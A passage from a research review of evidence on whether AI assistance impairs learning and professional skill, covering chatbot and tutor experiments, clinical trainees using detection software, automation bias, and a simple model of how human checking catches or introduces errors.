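In one of the pilot studies, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. The researchers had to switch to a different recruitment platform and record participants' screens to make sure that the quiz was unaided. Other online studies that rely only on instructions may also have AI users in their no-AI groups.

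### Trials in which AI users learned more

Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned about a week later to take another and write a new essay.

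| Unaided outcome | Gain from access to AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after learning | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) | 0.02 |
| Test a week later | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) | 0.07 |
| Essay a week later | 0.24 standard deviations | 0.08 |

The gains are modest. The 3.9-percentage-point gain on the later test is about 0.4 of a question out of ten. The gain on the first test may also be inflated, because students who had been using AI were more likely to break the rules during it. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted doing so, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the later results don't have this problem, but neither is quite statistically significant.

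The students with access to AI judged its effect much more accurately than the Turkish pupils did. They estimated that it had raised their later test scores by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Students without access thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

The outcomes may differ partly because AI took over different kinds of work. Students writing essays could hand the writing to ChatGPT, but their tests covered facts and concepts, which ChatGPT could explain. Students with access spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. In the mathematics and Trio experiments, learners could hand over the skill that the exam tested.

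The average effect of AI may also depend on the mix of users. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the students who used AI as working with it, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. A week later, the students who had worked with AI scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without access, those who did both scored 0.28 above it, and those who only had AI do the work scored 0.24 below it. That last group had about seven students, so its result could easily be chance. If the differences were causal, the average gain would disappear once about half of the users had AI do their work. In the Trio experiment, half of the classified users relied on AI heavily.

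Trials of AI systems designed to teach are mostly encouraging, though several compare AI with human tutors rather than with studying alone. In *StudentBench* (2026), students took a practice test for the GRE, the graduate school admission exam. They then had an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor, or no tutoring, and took a second test with different questions. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

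In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi report their trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. After tutoring that involved Google's AI, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% after tutoring by humans alone. The trial was exploratory, and both organisations had a stake in the result.

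*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform, Medly, with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at about 16. Pupils with access to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the others averaged 11.39, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 28% of the Medly group and 33% of the other group dropped out before that test.

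If the Medly group had lost pupils at the same rate as the other group, about 25 of its 332 finishers would not have taken the test. If those 25 were its best scorers and scores follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the group's average by about 1.2 marks. That is just under half of the gain, so the uneven dropout probably doesn't explain all of it. This rough calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the groups also lost different kinds of pupils.

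Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of mathematics learning, estimates a larger gain of 0.50 after allowing for publication bias, but its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72. These averages combine answer-giving chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so they are a poor guide to what a particular trainee will learn from a particular tool. If some of the studies let students keep the AI during the exam, the averages also include the AI's performance.

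### Whether the learner attempts an answer first

If people learn by committing to an answer and then correcting it, AI should harm learning most when learners see its answer before trying the problem themselves. The table compares the experiments on this point.

| AI system | Attempt before seeing an answer? | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Optional, and many pupils copied | Worse than no AI |
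| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Encouraged, because it gave hints | About the same as no AI |
| Coding assistant (Shen and Tamkin) | Optional, and about a third of users had it write all or most of the code | Worse than no AI |
| ChatGPT (Contractor and Reyes) | Optional, and most users asked for explanations | Somewhat better than no AI |
| AI tutors (*StudentBench*) | Yes, on a test whose mistakes guided the tutoring | Equivalent to human tutors |
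| LearnLM (Google and Eedi) | Encouraged, through questions that made pupils think | At least as good as human tutors |

Both clear losses occurred where learners could get a full answer without trying, rather than where the system pushed them to try first. But the systems differ in many other ways. For example, *StudentBench* tutors had an hour to teach and knew which questions each student had got wrong. Both would help even if the student had never attempted the questions alone.

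Experiments that steer people towards using the same AI tool differently give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four was Bastani and colleagues' trial, where pupils with GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those with GPT Base. In an experiment by Franco and colleagues, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. In an experiment by Bassner and colleagues, students learned about as much from ordinary ChatGPT as from a tutor designed to guide them.

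Even these experiments mostly changed more than the order. Some added a structured series of prompts, and one required students to take notes.

The Trio patterns suggest that attempting an answer first may be neither sufficient nor necessary for learning. The programmers who repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code had first tried to write it themselves, but they scored lowest, at 24%. They found out that their code was wrong without working out why. The two people who scored highest saw the AI's code first and then asked questions about it until they understood it. These groups had only four and two people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that beginners in algebra can learn efficiently from worked solutions.

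To test whether trying a problem before getting help makes a difference, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot with the same explanations, but lock it for a random half until they had submitted an answer. They could add another group that had to explain each correction before moving on. If the lock raised scores on work done without the chatbot only when people also had to explain, understanding the mistake would matter more than making the attempt.

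### From one task to years of training

Most of these experiments measured learning over an hour to a few weeks, while people take years to become experts. A programmer who learned little about Trio in an hour may learn it thoroughly over the next six months, when she has to debug her own program and explain its failures to colleagues. The experiments show that she can learn less from a task when AI does it for her, but not that she will be a worse programmer in ten years.

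People who learn less from each task may not learn less overall. Someone who learns 15% less from each task but completes 20% more tasks learns slightly more in total (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). In the Trio experiment, the two minutes saved out of about 25 would allow only about 9% more tasks, too few to offset a 15% loss. A tool that saved more time could more than offset the loss if people spent that time on more practice.

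The losses could also grow, because a trainee who misses the basics will find later material harder and may hand more of it to AI. This is especially likely if using AI also makes people give up sooner, as Liu and colleagues found. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

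Studies that cover longer periods have so far been observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that were easier to hand to AI with problems that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. This design can rule out some explanations, such as a decline in effort that affected all problems equally, but students weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

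*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and inferred AI use from patterns in their practice records. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users whom the researchers could link to the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better performance without AI.

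The paper's explanation is that only people who have acquired enough skill qualify. Suppose 100 beginners let AI do their practice problems and another 100 use it to understand their mistakes, and 5 of the first group and 30 of the second qualify for a contest. A study of the 35 qualifiers would mostly include people whom AI had helped, and it would miss the 95 who let AI do their practice and never qualified. Therefore, to learn whether AI stops people from becoming experts, researchers have to follow everyone who starts, including those who drop out or fail.

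## What clinical trainees can do after training with AI

Studies of medical trainees and AI measure how well trainees work with the AI, how well they work without it after training with it, and whether they adopt its errors. Never-skilling concerns how well they work without the AI, but most studies measure how well they work with it.

### Better results while the AI is on

*Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection* (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial called ENDOAID-TRAIN. At a Hong Kong hospital, 22 trainee endoscopists, each with fewer than 500 previous colonoscopies, performed colonoscopies with polyp-detection software switched on for a random half of patients. The table shows the share of patients in whom trainees found or removed each kind of growth.

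| | With AI (386 patients) | Without AI (380 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any adenoma (ADR) | 57.5% | 44.5% |
| ADR of trainees with under 200 colonoscopies | 60.0% | 41.9% |
| ADR of trainees with 200–500 colonoscopies | 56.5% | 45.5% |
| Adenoma under 5 mm | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| Advanced adenoma | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Removed growth that was not precancerous | 52.1% | 35.0% |

With AI, trainees found many more small adenomas, but they also removed more harmless growths. The difference in advanced adenomas was not statistically significant.

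The trial can't show what the trainees learned, because Lau and colleagues randomised patients rather than trainees. The same trainees worked with AI on some patients and without it on others, so no group of trainees had learned without AI.

A loss of skill could even have made the AI look more helpful than it was. Suppose the trainees would have had an unaided ADR of 50% if they had never used AI, but relying on it for other patients lowered this to 44.5%. The AI's real benefit would then be 7.5 percentage points, but the trial would still have measured 13. Lau and colleagues note that the unaided ADR was higher than in an earlier study at their hospital. That makes a large loss less likely, though the two studies may have included different kinds of patients.

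The results also show how AI can hide inexperience. With AI, the beginners had a slightly higher ADR than trainees who had done more colonoscopies, but without AI their ADR was slightly lower. Neither gap is statistically significant, but a supervisor who saw only the AI-assisted results would have had no reason to think the beginners were behind.

The ADR can also hide a benefit of AI, because a trainee who finds one of a patient's three adenomas scores the same as one who finds all three. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, six trainees examined 231 patients in pairs with experts, so the researchers could count the adenomas the trainees missed. AI did not significantly change the trainees' ADR, but they missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without.

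AI can help trainees in radiology too. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, junior residents detected 56.9% of cancers without AI and 61.6% with it. Fully qualified consultants detected 68.5% without AI, so the software closed less than half of the gap between residents and consultants.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight Italian radiology residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with AI always on screen. When AI was available on request, they asked for its scores 70% of the time. Their errors were smaller in both AI conditions than without AI. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with AI always on screen, where 1 is perfect agreement.

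The rise in agreement is weaker evidence of improvement than the fall in errors, because residents who all copy the same AI will agree even when it is wrong. Despite its title, the study does not measure upskilling or deskilling, because it did not test the residents without AI after they had worked with it.

### Working without AI after training with it

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing never-skilling. They examined the records of six endoscopists at one Polish centre, three of whom had trained with polyp-detection software and three without. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training.

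| Unaided result | Trained with AI | Trained without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any adenoma (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% | 5.3 points (2.9 to 7.6) |
| Sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.4 points (3.8 to 7.0) |
| Advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.5 points (−0.6 to 1.6) |
| Withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.8 minutes (0.6 to 1.0) |

The doctors who trained with the software found more growths on their own, whereas they should have found fewer if it had kept them from learning to search. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly, and that the habit lasted. The longer withdrawal times fit this explanation, but the researchers had no withdrawal time for 38% of the colonoscopies.

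This kind of AI may also leave trainees plenty of practice. A box on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but she still has to steer the camera, bring the growth into view and decide whether to remove it.

However, the confidence intervals are much too narrow, because they treat 6,000 colonoscopies as independent when only six doctors performed them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. Suppose that doctors' true ADRs have a standard deviation of 5 points, however they trained. Patients add some chance variation too, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for the gap between the groups. The gap between the averages of two groups of three doctors would then have a standard deviation of

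√(5²/3 + 5²/3 + 1.2²) ≈ 4.3 points.

Even if AI training made no difference, a gap of at least 5.3 points in either direction would occur about a fifth of the time. On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI training runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14.

The three doctors who trained with AI may also have been more able or had better teachers. The researchers did not randomly assign them to AI, had no data on their adenoma detection rates during training, and acknowledge that the doctors' mentors varied. They also cite a study in which trainees found more adenomas under supervisors who were good at finding them.

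The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues followed seven less experienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when it began. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards.

The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears after adjusting for differences such as patients' age (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so it is weak evidence of learning. With a starting rate of 31.9%, that interval includes both a fall to 27% and a rise to 39%.

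This result is less reassuring if the trainees would have improved without AI. Their last-phase colonoscopies came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. If 17 months of practice normally makes trainees better at finding polyps, AI may have held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADR stayed the same after their first 300 colonoscopies, so perhaps these trainees wouldn't have improved much anyway. A comparison group that never used AI could have settled this. Also, three of the seven trainees performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

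*Learning from the machine* did have a comparison group. Eight radiology residents read 150 chest X-rays alone, and the researchers then divided them into two groups of similar ability. One group read 200 X-rays with AI as a second reader, and the other read the same X-rays without it. Finally, both groups read another 150 without AI.

| | Group with AI in the middle stage | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
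| Abnormalities found in the middle stage | 53% | 43% |
| Abnormalities found afterwards, without AI | 44% | 46% |
| Overall accuracy afterwards, without AI | 80% | 80% |

Neither difference in the final stage was statistically significant. The AI improved the residents' work while they had it, but they seem to have learned little from it. The software's marks showed only that its reading differed from theirs, and they had no teacher to tell them which was right. If people learn by committing to an answer and then seeing it corrected, this may explain why reading each X-ray before seeing the AI's marks didn't help them more. The group without AI also improved little, so 200 X-rays without teaching may be too few to learn much from.

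*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned dental students to one of two hour-long training sessions on tooth decay in X-rays. A teacher showed one group the X-rays both with and without an AI's coloured markings, and showed the other group only the plain X-rays. The next day, 79 students judged the depth of decay on 60 tooth surfaces without AI. Those who had trained with AI got an average of 27.7 right, and the others got 27.4.

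Neither group did better than it had four weeks before the training, when the averages were 30.0 and 28.8. If the training taught students almost nothing, we can learn little from it about whether AI makes training better or worse.

In a study by Alkattan and colleagues, students' average error on a scale from 0 to 5 grew by nearly the same amount with AI training (0.09) as without it (0.12). The students who had trained with AI finished the final test faster (12.8 minutes compared with 15.8), but they were already faster before the training, and both groups sped up by about four minutes. Alkattan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI training improved students' efficiency, citing their smaller average errors.

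The amount of practice may explain some of the differences between studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, contrasts two studies of medical students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 cases became significantly better at identifying hip fractures. In the other, students practised on only 15 chest X-rays, and those with AI did no better than those without. According to the review, the chest software was also less accurate because it had to detect several kinds of abnormality.

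AI may also be nearly as useful as a teacher for some tasks. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, those with an expert teacher scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. But if residents could use the AI during the test, their scores would be a poor measure of what they had learned. The results are also imprecise because there were only 12 residents across three groups.

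### Adopting the AI's errors

Most studies relevant to mis-skilling show only automation bias, in which trainees accept an AI's errors while they can see its answer. These studies do not show that trainees repeat the errors when they work alone.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The researchers conclude that, for these students and this task, the harm from false explanations is "more potent and robust" than the benefit from correct ones, according to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026, *Study*).

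The finding is about immediate errors, not lasting learning. A student who accepts a false explanation of a rash today may still diagnose the next rash correctly on her own, or she may apply the false explanation again. Finding out would require testing her later without AI.

The immediate effect of AI explanations on students' average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a correct explanation raises accuracy by 2 points and a misleading one lowers it by 20. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, students gain 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points on average. If it is wrong on 10%, they lose 0.2 points.

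Students may also be unable to tell when an AI is misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. AI helped most when the students' own diagnoses were least accurate, but the students did not seem to reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful.

Savardi and colleagues are more optimistic about their radiology residents. When the AI's score was off by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was off by more than 3 points, their errors levelled off at a little under 3 points on average. The researchers call this resilience to deskilling, but it shows only that the residents resisted large errors in the AI scores they were shown.

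It is also unclear how much the residents copied the smaller errors. An X-ray that the AI misjudges may be hard for people too, and the residents did not score the same X-rays without AI.

Trainees who accept an AI's error could learn the wrong skill, known as mis-skilling, if nobody corrects them. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI corrected inexperienced residents' wrong diagnoses in 4.1% of cases and led them to abandon correct ones in 1.5%. Per 1,000 cases, that is 41 changes for the better and 15 for the worse. If the residents draw a lesson from every change and never find out which changes were wrong, about a quarter of their lessons will be wrong.

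AI might also make trainees more confident in errors they have already made. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that residents who reread mammograms with AI changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence usually rose. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the rise may have come from looking twice. A resident who gets no feedback on outcomes may never find out which of her confident answers were wrong.

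The only hint about whether clinical trainees keep an AI's errors comes from the unaided tests. If the residents who used the software in *Learning from the machine* had learned to repeat its false alarms, they should have raised more false alarms than the other group once it was off. Both groups correctly ruled out an abnormality 90% of the time. This is only weak evidence against mis-skilling, because an average across five abnormalities could hide a specific mistake.

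To test directly whether trainees learn an AI's errors, researchers could have some practise with software that regularly mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs, and others with software that reads skin folds correctly. A week later, both groups would read new X-rays without the software, including some with skin folds. If the first group did worse only on the X-rays with skin folds, it would have learned the software's error. The researchers would then have to correct this error in the trainees before the trainees saw patients.

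### What a decisive study would look like

The clinical evidence so far gives little support to never-skilling. Trainees who had used AI did not do clearly worse than others in any of the tests taken without AI. But the evidence against never-skilling is also weak, because most trainees used AI for only a short time, and the one study of a whole training programme included only three doctors who had trained with it.

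All of these tests also involved finding or grading something in an image, so they don't show what happens to a resident who asks a chatbot for a list of possible diagnoses every day for three years. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements with AI tools. The study covered more of the work that doctors do, but it measured critical thinking by asking the students about it, and a student who can no longer reason through a case alone may still rate her own thinking highly.

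A decisive study would follow everyone who starts radiology training at a few dozen hospitals until a year after they qualify, including those who drop out. Researchers would randomly assign each hospital to one of three policies:

- Residents see the AI's answer as soon as they open a scan.
- Residents see the AI's answer only after they submit their own.
- Residents don't see the AI's answers until their final year.

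Supervising radiologists could use the AI in all three groups, so no patients would lose its benefit. Assigning each whole hospital to one policy would make it harder for residents to pick up habits from colleagues under a different policy.

All residents would take a supervised test without AI before they started and every six months afterwards. The test would use new scans with diagnoses confirmed by surgery, biopsy or later scans, including some that the AI misreads. The researchers would also record how many scans each resident read during training, because residents using AI might learn less from each scan but read more scans.

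The study would have to be far larger than the existing ones. Suppose residents' test scores have a standard deviation of 8 points when they qualify, and a gap of 4 points would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap between two groups, researchers who assigned residents individually would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4/8)² ≈ 63 residents per group.

Assigning whole hospitals to each policy makes the study less precise, as assigning whole classes did in the Turkish school trial, so the study needs more residents. If each hospital has ten residents and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between hospitals, it needs 1.9 times as many as it would if residents were assigned individually, or about 120 per group. That means 12 hospitals per policy and 36 in total, plus some extra to allow for dropouts.

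If residents who saw the AI's answer immediately scored lower at the end than those who trained mostly without it, the researchers could have both groups work without AI for a month and then test them again. If the gap closed, the residents had probably relied on the AI out of habit or needed only a little practice. A gap that remained a year after they qualified would be strong evidence of never-skilling. If the gap appeared only on scans the AI tends to misread, mis-skilling would be the better explanation.

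Hospitals may refuse to let researchers decide when residents can use AI. Because hospitals adopt AI at different times, researchers could instead run a weaker but quicker study. It would compare the exam scores of residents who started before and after their hospital adopted AI, and check whether scores changed over the same years at hospitals that had not yet adopted it. Residents at all the hospitals would have to take the same exam without AI.

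## Whether unaided skill helps people catch AI errors

The worry about lost skill is based on the assumption that people who do a task well alone are also better at catching an AI's mistakes in it. The rapid review *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) found that studies of AI in research most often name domain expertise and oversight of AI output as the competency researchers need. This shows that many researchers share the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

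Someone who checks an AI's answer against her own can fail in two ways. She may make a mistake on the same case, or she may have the right answer and give it up when she sees that the AI disagrees. Write *a* for the chance that her own answer is right on a case the AI gets wrong, and *k* for the chance that she then keeps it. If this is her only way of checking, her detection rate is

*d* = *a* × *k*.

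Losing skill lowers *a*. If *k* is 50%, a fall in *a* from 90% to 60% lowers her detection rate from 45% to 30%. If she always deferred to the AI, *k* would be zero and her skill would make no difference.

### Experienced and inexperienced people given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes come from RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

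| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still misclassified over half of the images. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong unusually often, and radiologists might respond differently to software they knew from daily work.

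Two later studies found that experience protected people more fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

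Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77% of cases with sensible estimates and 45% with misleading ones. For residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%.

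The advanced residents also seem to have recognised the errors. Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents. But the misleading estimates were at least 33 percentage points from the sensible ones, so subtler errors might have fooled more of the advanced residents.

Experience is only a rough measure of skill, so it is better to measure how well people do without AI. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnose 100 eardrum images without AI, then again three months later with an AI's diagnoses. The AI's main diagnosis was wrong on five images. The paper's counts show how many of these errors each group of doctors avoided.

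| Doctors | Correct alone, all images | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | At least 14 of 25 (56%) |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | At least 8 of 25 (32%) |

The groups that did better without AI also caught more of its errors, which fits the concern that doctors who lose skill will catch fewer of them. But the comparison included only five images and 13 doctors. Professors may also be more willing than junior residents to contradict an AI, regardless of skill.

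### Why gaining from AI is a different question

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict whose accuracy improved with AI, and accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor.

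Skill may still help radiologists catch AI errors, since a radiologist's average improvement combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Suppose right advice corrects 50 of one radiologist's readings and wrong advice spoils 25, while for her colleague the numbers are 30 and 5. Both gain 25 correct readings, but wrong advice misleads the first radiologist five times as often.

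Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who were more accurate alone were more accurate with AI. When the researchers sorted the data into five bands by unaided error, the average error with AI rose from 8.0 points (on a 0–100 scale) in the lowest band to 14.9 in the highest. However, the AI was usually close to the truth, so this result is weak evidence about how people handle its mistakes. In the 371 readings where the AI was off by more than 80 points, it increased radiologists' errors by an average of 17 points.

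Later research has the same gap. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. Five found that experts followed AI recommendations less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Following advice less often can mean rejecting more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

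### Having the right answer and giving it up

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate both *a* and *k*. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

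The paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of these decisions. The doctors' own answers were right in 48 of the 92, so *a* was 52%. That rate is well below their usual accuracy, which suggests that the questions the AI got wrong were hard for people too. The doctors kept 31 of those 48 right answers, so *k* was 65%. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions, a detection rate of 34%.

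Doctors kept 23 of 25 right answers when no source seemed to them to support the AI's wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 when at least one did. If *k* rose from 65% to 92% in all cases, the detection rate would rise from 34% to 48%. If only skill improved, *a* would have to rise from 52% to 74% to reach the same rate. But the apparent support may not have caused all of the difference in how often doctors kept right answers, because a doctor who already doubts her own answer may judge the AI's sources more favourably.

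People can also fail to use a skill they still have. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study in which ten readers examined the same mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader detected 71% alone and 39% with AI. They are unlikely to have lost that much skill in six weeks.

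Even experts who are asked to look for errors miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Working well with AI also seems to be partly a separate ability from working well alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes research by Riedl and Weidmann in which people's ability to solve problems alone was statistically distinct from their ability to solve them with AI. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) notes that a person may also spot an error without being able to do the task. For example, a manager who couldn't prepare a tax return may still see that the AI has entered last year's income.

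### How lower checking and lower skill combine

The share of outputs that are wrong and go uncaught is *p* × (1 − *v* × *d*), where *p* is the error rate, *v* is the checking rate and *d* is the detection rate. The table uses invented numbers to show how this share changes when several of the rates change.

| Situation | *p* | *v* | *d* | Errors caught | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
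| At the start | 5% | 80% | 80% | 64% | 1.8% |
| Habit reduces checking | 5% | 30% | 80% | 24% | 3.8% |
| People also lose some skill | 5% | 30% | 60% | 18% | 4.1% |
| The AI improves, but its users have little skill | 2% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 1.8% |

In the third row, the loss of skill raises the share of outputs that are wrong and get through by only 0.3 percentage points, because people rarely check and so rarely use their skill. If they still checked 80% of outputs, the same loss would raise that share from 1.8% to 2.6%. A hospital whose doctors rarely check may therefore see little sign that they are losing skill until it asks them to check more.

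The last row has the same result as the first, so a manager who counted only errors would think nothing had changed. But with the better AI, the original staff would have let through errors in only 0.7% of outputs. The new staff also depend much more on the AI. If its error rate returned to 5%, perhaps because the hospital bought different scanners, they would let through errors in 4.6% of outputs.

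The changes can also reinforce each other. Checking is worth less to someone who catches fewer errors, so a user who loses some skill may have good reason to stop checking, as the bookkeeper would if her detection rate fell. She would then get less practice, which could lower her detection rate further.

Over time, fewer people may become experts, which would leave fewer to teach trainees or audit the AI. With fewer audits, users would be less likely to learn that they check too little. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this cycle than for others.

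| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliable output leads people to check less | Short experiments support it, but researchers haven't tracked it over many months |
| Less practice lowers unaided skill | People lose mental skills when they stop a task altogether, but studies of doctors using AI disagree |
| Less skilled people catch fewer AI errors | Comparisons between people mostly support it, but nobody seems to have followed the same people as they lost skill |
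| People who catch fewer errors check less | Assumed, because checking is worth less to them |
| Having fewer experts weakens training and audits | Assumed |

If any of these steps is weak, the decline could stop early. For example, a radiologist who still reads many scans without AI may keep her skill even if she rarely checks the AI's readings.

### When overriding the AI does harm

The strongest objection to preserving unaided skill is that once an AI outperforms experts, they may do more harm than good by overruling it. The formula above leaves this out because it counts only the errors that people fail to catch. Write *f* for the chance that a check replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The share of final answers that are wrong is then

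*p* × (1 − *v* × *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *f*,

and checking improves accuracy only if *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The eardrum study shows how this can happen. The AI alone would have been wrong in 15 of the three professors' 300 readings. The professors corrected 11 of those errors but gave wrong diagnoses in 27 readings where the AI was right, for a total of 31 errors. They therefore corrected 73% of the AI's errors (*d*) and rejected 9.5% of its 285 correct answers (*f*). At those rates, their checking would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 11% of images, but it was wrong on 5%.

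When doctors rejected an AI diagnosis that differed from their initial one, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases. Even the professors were right in only 11 of 26.

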